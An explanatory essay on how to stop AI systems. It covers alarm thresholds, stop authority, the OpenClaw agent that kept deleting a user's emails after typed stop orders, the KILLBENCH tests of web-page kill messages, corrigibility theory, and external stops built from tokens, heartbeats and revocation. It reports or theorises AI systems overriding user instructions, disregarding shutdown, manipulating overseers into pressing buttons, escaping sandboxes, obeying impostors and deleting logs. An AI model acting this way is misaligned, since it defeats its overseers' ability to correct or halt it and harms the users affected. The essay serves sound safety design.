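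The 7% trigger halted the market four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March, it did so one second after trading opened. Automatic messages promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. CME halted its related contracts by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, even with its staff already on the line, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

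A known threshold may also change how people behave near it. If traders expect a halt once prices have fallen 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which price swings and trading rise sharply near the threshold, making a halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supported the model's predictions.

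The exchanges' working group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell as much as 6.07% without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell as much as 12.18% without reaching 13%. The low points of a few days are weak evidence about how traders behave in the minutes before a halt, and on 16 March there was almost no approach to the 7% trigger to study.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, examined detailed data from around the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them. Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after trading resumed but encouraged people to buy the stocks that had fallen most. The dispute remains open because there have been so few market-wide halts to study. The clearest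 precaution for an AI service is to avoid a long public countdown to a stop, because a countdown would give users a reason to rush their remaining jobs through.

### A hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program many American hospitals use, scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the chance of developing sepsis within six hours. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's clinical AI committee, says the model alerts staff at a score of 6. If the score were an accurate percentage, the threshold rule would imply that missing a case is about 16 times as bad as a needless alert.

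In April 2020, nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle, and the committee switched the sepsis model off. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model had learned from earlier patients.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the increase. Between the third week before each hospital system's first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Part of the increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not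 test whether the alerts were correct.

The committee therefore acted on the nurses' reports and its own clinical judgement, without proof that the model had become less accurate. That was reasonable if losing the model would do little harm. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test of the model's first version in two emergency departments, found that it missed too many cases to be useful and was about as good as random alerts at not flagging healthy patients. Needless alerts also make staff less responsive to other alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which it attributes partly to alert fatigue.

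An automatic check could have prompted the committee sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients setting off alerts had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months. It reached 15% in the second week after the first case, but Michigan did not switch its model off until between the third and fourth weeks. A rise of that size should prompt a review rather than an automatic shutdown, because the check cannot distinguish a failing model from sicker patients.

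### Who should have stop authority?

Michigan's nurses could see the problem, but they needed a committee to stop it. Giving more people the authority to order a stop removes that delay and makes it more likely that somebody acts. If five people notice a danger and each has a 30% chance of ordering a stop, the chance that at least one does is 83%. This assumes they decide independently, but people often wait to see what others do.

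Car factories have long given ordinary workers the power to trigger a stop. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a defect can pull a cord that calls a team leader. If they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. Stopping is therefore the default once a worker pulls the cord, but a problem solved in time does not interrupt production.

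People who have formal authority to order a stop do not always use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test on the well gave abnormal readings, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died. A person who stops work is immediately responsible for a visible delay, and no one sees the accident they may have prevented. Managers can reduce the pressure to continue by promising not to punish honest mistakes and by requiring a pause until someone has explained any abnormal reading.

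The main argument against giving many people the authority to stop a system is that needless stops add up. If 500 employees each order one needless stop every ten years, the company will have about one a week. Wide authority also makes sabotage easier. An angry employee or a thief with a stolen password could take down a service that a hospital relies on, and each additional person with access has a password that could be stolen.

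Both objections apply mainly to broad stops, so a company can let fewer people order a stop the more it would halt. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. A company could allow any user to pause their own session and any member of staff on duty to suspend an agent. Halting everything could require two people, but to avoid delay, one person could order a halt that lasts 15 minutes unless a second person extends it. Recording who ordered each stop would discourage misuse without slowing anyone down.

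Who decides also affects the threshold. A company bears most of the cost of interrupting its service, while its users or strangers may bear most of the harm if it continues. In the email example, a manager who counted only a tenth of the £1,980 loss would wait to pause the system until the chance of a fault reached 9%, although the right threshold is 1%. This is a reason to give some authority to people who answer for the users' safety, such as nurses and teachers. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some American proposals would go further and authorise government officials to order a stop.

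## Can an AI system be relied on to obey an instruction to stop?

Someone with the authority to stop an AI agent will probably begin by telling it to stop. In February 2026, this didn't work for Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. She had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on a user's own computer, access to her email. According to her post on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting emails in bulk.

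Yue's screenshots of the chat show that she tried to stop the agent from her phone. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

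It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Both accounts trace back to Yue's own posts.

### Why a typed order is only more text

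A language model chooses its next action by processing the text in its context window, which has a limited size. For an email agent, that text includes the user's instructions, the emails it has opened and a record of its own commands. When the window fills, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it waited for her approval. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait.

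An order to stop goes into the same context window as the model's other input. Training makes a model likely to give a user's order a lot of weight, but everything else in the window also influences its next action. In this case, that included the agent's own note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Nothing in the model forces it to halt. It is also unclear from the screenshots whether the model processed Yue's orders at all during those minutes. If they were queued behind the current task, even a perfectly obedient model would have carried on.

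OpenClaw already had a stop command that did not depend on the model. Tom's Hardware reports that other users told Yue the software would recognise a message containing only the word "stop". She had used longer phrases, so her orders went to the model as ordinary conversation. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a task. The release notes do not link the change to her case, but OpenClaw's current help page lists all three orders she typed.

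The longer list would have helped Yue, but the software still requires the whole message to match a listed phrase. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so it would go to the model. Someone whose inbox is disappearing is more likely to type that sentence than to remember a listed phrase. A longer list also causes more accidental stops, since a user might type "do not do that" to reject one suggestion and end the whole task. An accidental stop does little harm compared with a missed order, which can lead to the loss of an inbox. A stop button on the phone, connected directly to the program that runs the agent, would let the user stop it without having to choose any words.

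### Stopping a stranger's agent

Yue owned both the agent and the computer, but someone whose website another person's agent is attacking controls neither, and may be able to reach the agent only through the text on the site's pages. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether such text could work as a kill switch. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, places a message on a web page and records whether an agent that reads it abandons a harmful task.

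The benchmark has 550 harmful tasks on seven websites built for testing. The tasks include collecting people's contact details, spreading misinformation and looking for security holes. Lee and colleagues started with 55 direct requests and reworded each in ten ways known to make models less likely to refuse. Another 250 harmless tasks test how the messages affect legitimate agents.

The tests used four kinds of message. One imitates an official command to the agent, and another is a legal notice that bans automated visitors. A third is a string of characters, found by computer search, that makes a different model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from a search of many candidate texts for one that leads models to conclude that their task is illegitimate.

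An agent has halted if it ends the task or refuses to continue, and then does nothing more to advance it. A refusal followed by another click on the task does not count. The main score covers only agents that got as far as the message, so it excludes those that rejected the request at the outset. It is the percentage of these agents that halted on first reading the message, before doing anything harmful:

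| Model | Average for all messages and set-ups | AutoGuard, text-only agent | AutoGuard, agent that also sees images | AutoGuard, agent told to ignore such messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 83% | 91% | 19% |
| Grok-4.3 | 42% | 74% | 98% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6 | 26% | 48% | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5, uncensored | 19% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma4 | 9% | 22% | 26% | 1% |

Even the best message therefore halts an agent only some of the time. If a criminal ran 100 text-only agents on GPT-5.2, about 24 would refuse the task immediately and AutoGuard would halt another 63 on first reading, leaving 13 to carry on. If the criminal added one instruction to ignore messages of this kind, about 57 would carry on. People who misuse agents have good reason to add that instruction.

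The uncensored model is a version of Qwen3.5 with its trained refusals removed. The legal notice halted it in fewer than 1% of trials, compared with 73% for the text-only GPT-5.2 agent. AutoGuard still halted the uncensored model in 39%. Removing a model's refusals of harmful requests evidently doesn't remove its tendency to follow instructions it finds on a page.

Every message also disrupted legitimate agents. Agents running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of the harmless tasks with no message, 22% with AutoGuard, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the imitation command. They completed 48% with the string of characters, but that message hardly stopped malicious agents either. A shop that put the imitation command on every page would block almost every customer's shopping agent. Lee and colleagues suggest putting messages only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and tools for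 exporting data in bulk. This would limit the disruption, but it would still affect legitimate agents that need to make payments.

These rates are also higher than a real website should expect, because the researchers made sure every agent received the message. They placed it on the second page each agent opened, in a form the agent's software could read. On a real site, an agent might never visit that page, or its software might strip the message out. If only half of the malicious agents received it, an 83% halt rate would fall to about 41%. The researchers also ran each combination of model, message and set-up only once, and did not measure whether the agents that carried on achieved anything harmful.

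Making agents more secure could weaken this kind of stop further. In prompt injection, attackers use the same route, hiding instructions in a web page or email so that an agent carries them out. Developers try to make agents disregard such text, and those agents may also disregard a website owner's instruction to stop.

KILLBENCH shows how much a model's response to the same text can depend on its training and its other instructions. It doesn't measure how often a model obeys its own user, whose orders normally carry more authority than text on a stranger's page.

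### When deferring to a human pays

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Even without a survival instinct, a capable AI has a reason to keep running under almost any goal, because it cannot finish its task after someone has switched it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown, and does not work against the people trying to correct it.

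*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes one possible source of corrigibility. An AI is considering an action whose value to a human is u, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. The AI is trying to do what is best for the human but is unsure what u is. The human knows u and is rational, so they allow the action if u is positive and switch the AI off if u is negative.

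Acting at once is worth the average value of u, written E[u]. Deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)], because the human replaces every negative outcome with 0. This can never be less than the better of the AI's other two options:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Suppose the school's email agent is considering deleting old messages. There is a 90% chance that the office wants this, in which case deleting them is worth +10, and a 10% chance that it would destroy records the office needs, in which case it is worth −20.

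- **Acting at once:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- **Deferring:** 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The agent gains 2 by deferring, the expected loss that the human prevents. An order to stop is valuable to such an agent because it shows that the action would do harm.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, they block some useful clear-outs and allow some harmful ones. The value of deferring becomes:

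0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only when e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. An agent that expects the clerk to be wrong a quarter of the time would calculate that it does better by going ahead without asking.

The more confident the agent is that its action is good, the more reliable the human must be for deferring to be worthwhile. If the agent puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the clerk's error rate. Deferring is then better only if the clerk is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the agent is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a human who never makes mistakes.

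That is a serious weakness, because people most need to stop a system that is confidently wrong. An agent may be 99% sure because it has learned the office's wishes well or because it has misunderstood them, and its calculation gives the same result in both cases. The game also assumes that the AI's goal is to serve the human's interests and that it chooses by calculating expected values, which is not how developers build today's language models. The game gives developers a reason to train models to remain uncertain about what people want, but it does not predict whether a particular model will obey an order.

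### Learning from interruptions

An AI can also learn to avoid interruptions without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that bring higher rewards. If people often interrupt one kind of work, the program gets less reward from it and may stop doing it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more important and earns a larger reward, but when it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Suppose fetching earns 10 and sorting earns 6. If it rains half the time and an interrupted trip earns nothing, fetching earns only 5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though the person interrupted it only to protect it from the rain.

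Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. For example, a safely interruptible robot that values fetching things from outside at 10 would still value it at 10 after being interrupted. It would keep going outside, and a person could still bring it in.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that some learning methods are safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't teach the agent to avoid or seek them, and that others are not. The standard method Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, so an action that a person forces it to take next does not affect the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, including a forced one, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong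 show how to modify Sarsa to remove the distortion.

The proofs apply only if the agent keeps trying different actions and some early attempts to interrupt it fail, so that it can learn what uninterrupted work is worth. The probability that an interruption works can then rise towards certainty. The results describe what the agent learns in the long run and do not guarantee how it will behave on any particular day.

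"Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes that the interruption works, because it overrides whatever the agent was going to do. Safe interruptibility removes one way an agent could learn to avoid its off switch, but it doesn't show that an agent that already understands the switch will leave it alone.

### Why indifference is hard to specify

Perhaps designers could give an AI a goal that makes it indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues (2015) examined this idea in *Corrigibility*. They wanted an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor encourages the press, and otherwise does its normal job. Any AI systems it builds should also shut down.

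Simply rewarding an AI for shutting down does not ensure that it will obey an instruction to stop. If the AI values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 5, it has a reason to block the shutdown button. If it values shutdown at 15, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 appears to remove both incentives, and the designers could have the AI recalculate that value as circumstances change so that it always equals the value of continuing.

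The recalculation is meant to make a robot indifferent to its shutdown button, but it can give the robot a reason to manipulate the people who press it. Suppose a delivery robot's work is worth 10 on dry days and 2 on wet days, and half the days are wet. Its work is worth 6 on average, so shutdown should also be worth 6. If the robot finds a way to make people press the button on every wet day, the button goes unpressed only on dry days, when the work is worth 10. The rule then raises the value of shutdown to 10 to match, and the robot scores 10 every day instead of averaging 6.

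Even with that loophole closed, an AI that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to keep the button working, though it also has none to block it. If the button's cable lies across a robot's shortest route, the robot has no reason to avoid damaging it. It also has no reason to build a shutdown button into any system it creates. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

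### Giving an AI the goal of shutting down

Conitzer explores the opposite approach, building on earlier proposals by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson. The AI's main goal would be to get itself shut down, and useful work would be its second choice. It would do the work while it was too weak to reach the off switch, but if it became dangerously capable, it could reach the switch and would use it.

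The design places one sandbox, a closed computing environment, inside another. The off switch is between them:

1. The outer sandbox is as hard to escape as its builders can make it.
2. The inner sandbox is deliberately weaker, so that any capability that would worry the builders also gives the AI a way out of it.
3. Once outside the inner sandbox, the AI can immediately press a simple and reliable off switch.

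For example, builders worried about the AI gaining unrestricted access to the internet could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. If the AI ever became able to open any page, or to persuade a person to open one, it could immediately achieve its goal of being shut down. It would therefore have a reason to reveal abilities that an AI under ordinary monitoring might hide.

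Conitzer raises many objections to the idea. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or launch other AI systems first to make sure it stayed off. It might also delay the shutdown to make changes in the world that would improve its chances of success. The builders could specify a quick shutdown with few side effects, but they would have to define those terms precisely. They might also fail to foresee a dangerous capability, in which case that capability would not open the inner sandbox.

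Developers also have to instill goals through training rather than insert them directly, and a model can behave correctly in every test without having learned the intended goal. A model that has also learned to complete every task it receives might delay shutting down until it has finished its secondary work.

People could also defeat the scheme. If a profitable system shut itself down, its owners might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, repeating this until the safeguard no longer worked. Or the AI might run for years without finding the switch while hospitals and businesses came to depend on it, so that its eventual shutdown would cause harm even if everything worked as designed.

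Even so, the proposal has an advantage over schemes that wait for a human order, because it does not require people to notice the danger and then give up a useful system. Conitzer presents it as an addition to other safety measures. It is an idea for future systems, and a school or company could not use it to stop the agents it runs today.

### What willingness to stop can add

A model's willingness to stop helps most with a clean stop, in which the agent finishes or undoes its current step before losing access. A cooperative agent can also report which emails it has already sent. It can follow a narrow order, such as to stop emailing one family, where an external control might have to suspend all email. An external stop is also more likely to work on a system that is not trying to evade it.

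A model's willingness to obey cannot guarantee that the system stops, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also affect how the model responds to the order. Suppose an external stop fails once in 100 attempts and the model normally disregards one stop order in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, both occur once in 1,000 attempts. But if the model disregards half of all stop orders when it is already malfunctioning, both occur once in 200. If the model also interferes with the external stop, the one-in-100 failure rate for that stop no longer holds.

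Relying on a model to obey also uses up time. Yue spent at least three minutes typing messages before she ended the processes on her computer. Separate software can limit that delay by enforcing a deadline. If it cut off the school's email agent's access ten seconds after the order to stop, the agent could ignore the order and still send only about three more emails.

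## How is a stop built outside the system it has to stop?

The software that cuts off the school's email agent after ten seconds is useful only if it still works when the agent has gone wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that in industry, the ability to halt a process is built into the installation around it rather than the process itself. The equivalent for AI is an out-of-band stop, which acts through a channel that the AI system does not use, read or control.

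An out-of-band stop should share no process, credential, network path or power supply with the system it stops. A stop button inside the agent's own program may not work if the program has frozen. If the stop and the agent use the same administrator account, the agent can undo the stop, and locking the account to halt the agent also locks out the people trying to stop it. An agent that floods an office's internet connection may block a stop order sent over it. If the stop runs on a server in a school basement, a power cut there disables it while the agent keeps running on a cloud provider's servers.

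The agent should also be unable to read the stop's settings. An agent that can see that sending 20 emails a minute will set off an alarm can send 19. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, argues that if engineers cannot build a reliable stop inside an agent, a law requiring one cannot create it. The stop therefore has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get round.

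Some of this separation is now built into hardware. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA's Sentry design monitors agents from a security zone separate from the machine hosting them. NVIDIA says that if an agent tries to leave its boundary, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds. Sentry would not quarantine the school's agent for emailing parents to demand fees, because the agent is allowed to send email.

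### Stop buttons inside the agent's software

Most developers build agents on a framework, ready-made software that passes messages between a model and its tools. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used frameworks. The main tests used small programs with no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework.

Five of the six frameworks can ask for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, only the branch waiting for approval paused while parallel branches of the same step kept running. If the school's agent asks the clerk to approve a new fee and emails parents about it in a parallel branch, the parents will already have received the demand even if the clerk rejects the fee. Khan also found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a task as cancelled or timed out.

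When live AI models planned the work, an action was carried out during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The flaw appears only if the model plans the two actions in parallel. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and no action was carried out during a pause. An office could therefore use such an agent for months without a problem, then encounter the flaw after an update changed how the model planned its work.

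Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that checks every action before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a cancellation. It blocked every failure the tests had found and added about a millisecond to each change. Khan designed both the tests and the remedy. The result also holds only if the agent has no other route to the outside world, since an agent that knows the mail server's password, for example, can bypass SoundGate.

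### Where a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues call each place where a stop can act an "intervention level". For an agent like the school's, the main levels are:

| Level | What halts | What keeps running | Who usually controls it | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | One email or payment | The agent, which may try another way | Whoever runs the gate | The task that needed the call |
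| Session | One run of the agent | Other runs and queued jobs | The user or the product's operator | That user's work |
| Credentials | Access to the accounts they open | The agent's program and any other keys it holds | The accounts' owner | Anything that shares the credentials |
| Network access | Contact with other machines | Local programs and jobs already handed over | The organisation's network staff or cloud company | Other programs on the same connection |
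| Model service | The choice of new actions | Scripts the agent has already started | Whoever hosts the model | Other products, if the whole service stops |
| Servers | Every program on them | Copies on other servers | The data centre or cloud company | Other services on those servers |
| Chips | All computing on them | Other chips | The chips' owner | Every model that uses them |

A stop that covers fewer actions leaves the agent more ways around it. If a gate blocks an email, the agent might post the same message on the school's website.

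The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends two of these levels for emergencies. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its link to the service running the model.

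Cutting the link between the agent's program and the model works because the program cannot choose a new action without a reply from the model. However, the program may already have started a script that can keep running without the model, such as one that emails 600 parents. The program may also switch to a backup model from another company.

Restricting the network deals with both problems if the script runs on the agent's own machine. The NCSC advises organisations to block connections by default where possible and allow only those on a list. In an emergency, the office can then take the model, its backup and the mail server off the list together.

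An outside stop also needs a link that someone can cut. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises running the agent, its supporting systems and the model service separately where possible. Yet the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction has no outside connection and uses a locally hosted model. This makes it hard for an agent to reach anyone else, but if the model and the agent share one machine, the surest way to stop the agent is to shut the machine down.

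A company that buys an agent also has to settle whether it or the vendor controls the kill switch, a question raised in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The vendor typically controls the sessions and the model service, while the customer controls its own accounts and network. The customer should have at least one stop that works without the vendor, because the vendor's support staff may not answer at night. In the same article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity. If the email agent shares an account with the payroll program, revoking that account's access also stops salary payments.

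Some products now combine several levels. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a tool that shuts down an agent where it runs, prevents it from restarting and cuts its access to the company's network. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, warns that staff first have to work out which agent to stop. That is harder when hundreds of agents use the same few accounts, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

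### Keys that keep working

An agent usually proves its right to use a service with an access token, a digital pass that expires after a fixed time. Many services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired. If the office cancels a 60-minute token just after the agent receives it, such a service will keep accepting it for almost an hour, during which an agent sending 20 emails a minute could send almost 1,200 more.

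There are several ways to shorten that time:

| Design | Most emails after the office revokes access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked only for expiry | 1,200 | 24 renewals a day |
| 5-minute token, checked only for expiry | 100 | 288 renewals a day |
| Token that also runs out after 50 emails | 50 | A renewal every 2.5 minutes at full speed |
| Any token, checked with its issuer on every call | Only those that have already passed the check | A delay on every call, and no service if the issuer is unreachable |

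Designers disagree about which of these drawbacks to accept. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, recommends tokens that last less than an hour instead of a way to revoke them, and its tokens for short-lived helpers typically last only minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says expiry times are ill-suited to agents that act quickly and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. For the school's agent, the operation limit is the better protection because harm grows with the number of emails, but the limit would not prevent a single disastrous leak.

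Checking each call with the issuer gives the fastest stop, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that every check requires a trip across the network. If one agent has passed its authority to another, the service may have to check every link in the chain. With four links and 50 milliseconds per check, an agent would wait a fifth of a second per email, or four seconds a minute if it sends 20 emails in that time. That delay hardly matters for an email agent, but it would be too long for a program trading shares.

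Even a service that can check every call may not do so. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns about stale "allow" decisions, where a service checks an agent's permission at the start and keeps applying the answer after the permission has changed. The agencies recommend a central check on each request.

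The agent can also work without holding any credentials. The NCSC suggests a proxy, a program between the agent and the services it uses, which adds the credentials to each request. To stop the agent, the office sets the proxy to block its requests, and the agent has no credentials of its own to use instead. The proxy becomes a valuable target, since it holds the credentials for every agent behind it.

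### Queues, sub-agents and copies

Revoking an agent's token doesn't cancel work the agent has already handed to other systems. The school's agent may have left messages in a queue, scheduled a reminder for Friday and asked a payment service to reserve some money. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a controller can confirm a cancellation, revoke the token and see the program exit while another machine completes the reserved payment.

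Their remedy puts the final check in the service that would carry out the action. Suppose the school numbers each period of permission and the agent is working under number 7. To stop the agent, the office retires number 7 in a central record, so nobody can issue new work under it. It then tells the mail server, the scheduler and the payment service to refuse anything marked 7. When Friday's reminder comes due, the mail server rejects it.

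Zhu and Wang tested the idea in software, without real outside services. In three runs, they only cancelled the task or retired the permission centrally, and an action scheduled earlier still took effect. In four other runs, the receiving service also had its block in place and refused the action, even after a restart. The runs show that the mechanism works as designed, but a real mail or payment company would have to support it.

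This is also a better fix for the misleading dashboard, which shows "stopped" because the agent's own program has ended. Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A result of "stopped" requires evidence from every registered service that could still act. If the payment company does not reply, the result stays indeterminate however long the office waits, and the clerk knows to call that company.

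An agent is harder to stop when it has started sub-agents to do part of its work. If the school's agent starts three and each of those starts three more, ending the original leaves 12 running. An operator who needs 30 seconds to find and stop each one will take six minutes. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity service that automatically finds all of an agent's descendants when someone deletes it, and revokes their keys. The service can only find sub-agents that it has on record.

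Unrecorded agents need a different remedy. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not listed. They also say agents should not delegate work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record. An unlisted copy that starts itself on a forgotten server may still run, but it will be refused access to the school's mail.

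A paused copy of an agent can also resume with its old credentials. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in closed environments, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones whenever an environment restarts. Deleting the environment prevents a paused agent inside it from resuming.

Stopping every descendant can interrupt work that is still authorized. For example, the email agent might use a translation agent that also works, with valid permission, for the admissions office. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing only the link between the email agent and the translator. Zhu and Wang add that the translator may continue a job only if the admissions office's permission independently covers it. Otherwise, the wrong fee letters could go out under the admissions office's authority.

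### Permission that has to be renewed

All these stops require an order to reach somebody. With a heartbeat, the system may instead act only while it keeps receiving permission, so it stops if the permission stops arriving. Train drivers have long worked with a similar device, the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if they let go.

Suppose a control server sends the email agent a signed permission every 10 seconds, valid for 30 seconds. The agent attaches the latest one to each email, and the mail server refuses any email whose permission has expired. To stop the agent, the office tells the control server to send no more. The agent can then send at most 10 further emails, even if it ignores every order. If the network fails instead, the sequence is:

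1. At 10:00:00 the agent receives a permission that lasts until 10:00:30.
2. At 10:00:04 its connection to the control server fails. It can still reach the mail server, so it keeps working.
3. At 10:00:10 and 10:00:20 renewals fail to arrive, but the permission is still valid.
4. At 10:00:30 the permission expires and the mail server refuses the next email.
5. At 10:02:00 the connection returns. The clerk checks that nobody ordered a stop during the gap, then lets the control server resume.

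The mail server must check whether the agent's permission has expired, because a faulty agent might ignore its own clock. If the server's clock is 20 seconds slow, the agent gets 20 extra seconds. Zhu and Wang accept an expired permission as evidence of a stop only if the clock is trustworthy and its possible error is known.

A shorter permission stops the agent sooner but causes more false stops. The control server sends 8,640 renewals a day. If 1% are lost and a single loss stops the agent, it will stop about 86 times a day. If it takes three losses in a row, the agent will stop about three times a year. This assumes the losses are unrelated, but real network faults often last long enough to block several renewals in a row.

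Heartbeats can also limit how long a sub-agent continues after its parent stops, a period known as the zombie window. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that remain valid only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. These windows can add up along a chain of agents. If each agent can give the one below it a new 30-second permission just before its own expires, the third agent could continue for 90 seconds. *AIP* prevents this by not letting any agent pass on a permission that outlasts its own.

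The main weakness is the control server. If 500 agents depend on it and it crashes, all 500 stop within 30 seconds. A second server in another building would keep the agents running, but the office would then have to stop both servers to shut the agents down, because either one could keep renewing the permissions. If agents needed permission from both servers, the office could stop them through either one, but they would also stop whenever one server failed. That is tolerable for an email agent, but a hospital alarm needs a simpler fallback that takes over when permission expires.

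### Protecting the stop from attack

A stop also has to reject orders from impostors. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. An external stop has the same weakness if it relies on a display name to verify who gave an order.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures on commands, which let the receiving system verify who sent an order and that nobody has altered it. They also recommend checking that messages are fresh, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine stop or resume order and send it again later.

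These checks take time. If the clerk needs two minutes to find a security key and sign in, the email agent sends 40 more messages. The school can do most of the checking beforehand by having the clerk sign in at the start of the day, or by putting a physical button in an office that only staff can enter. The checks then delay people outside the office, who should have to prove who they are.

Requiring two people to approve a stop makes the conflict worse because it adds delay. If the second manager takes five minutes to answer, the agent sends 100 more emails, unless one person can order a temporary halt first. The two-person rule is more useful for restarting the agent, raising an alarm threshold or disabling the stop, where a delay usually does little harm. Someone who stole one password could then interrupt the service but could not remove its protection.

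The agent must not be able to alter the logs. The agencies give the example of an agent with permission to install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" in the same request, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. The log should also include each service's reply to a stop order, so that staff can see which part failed.

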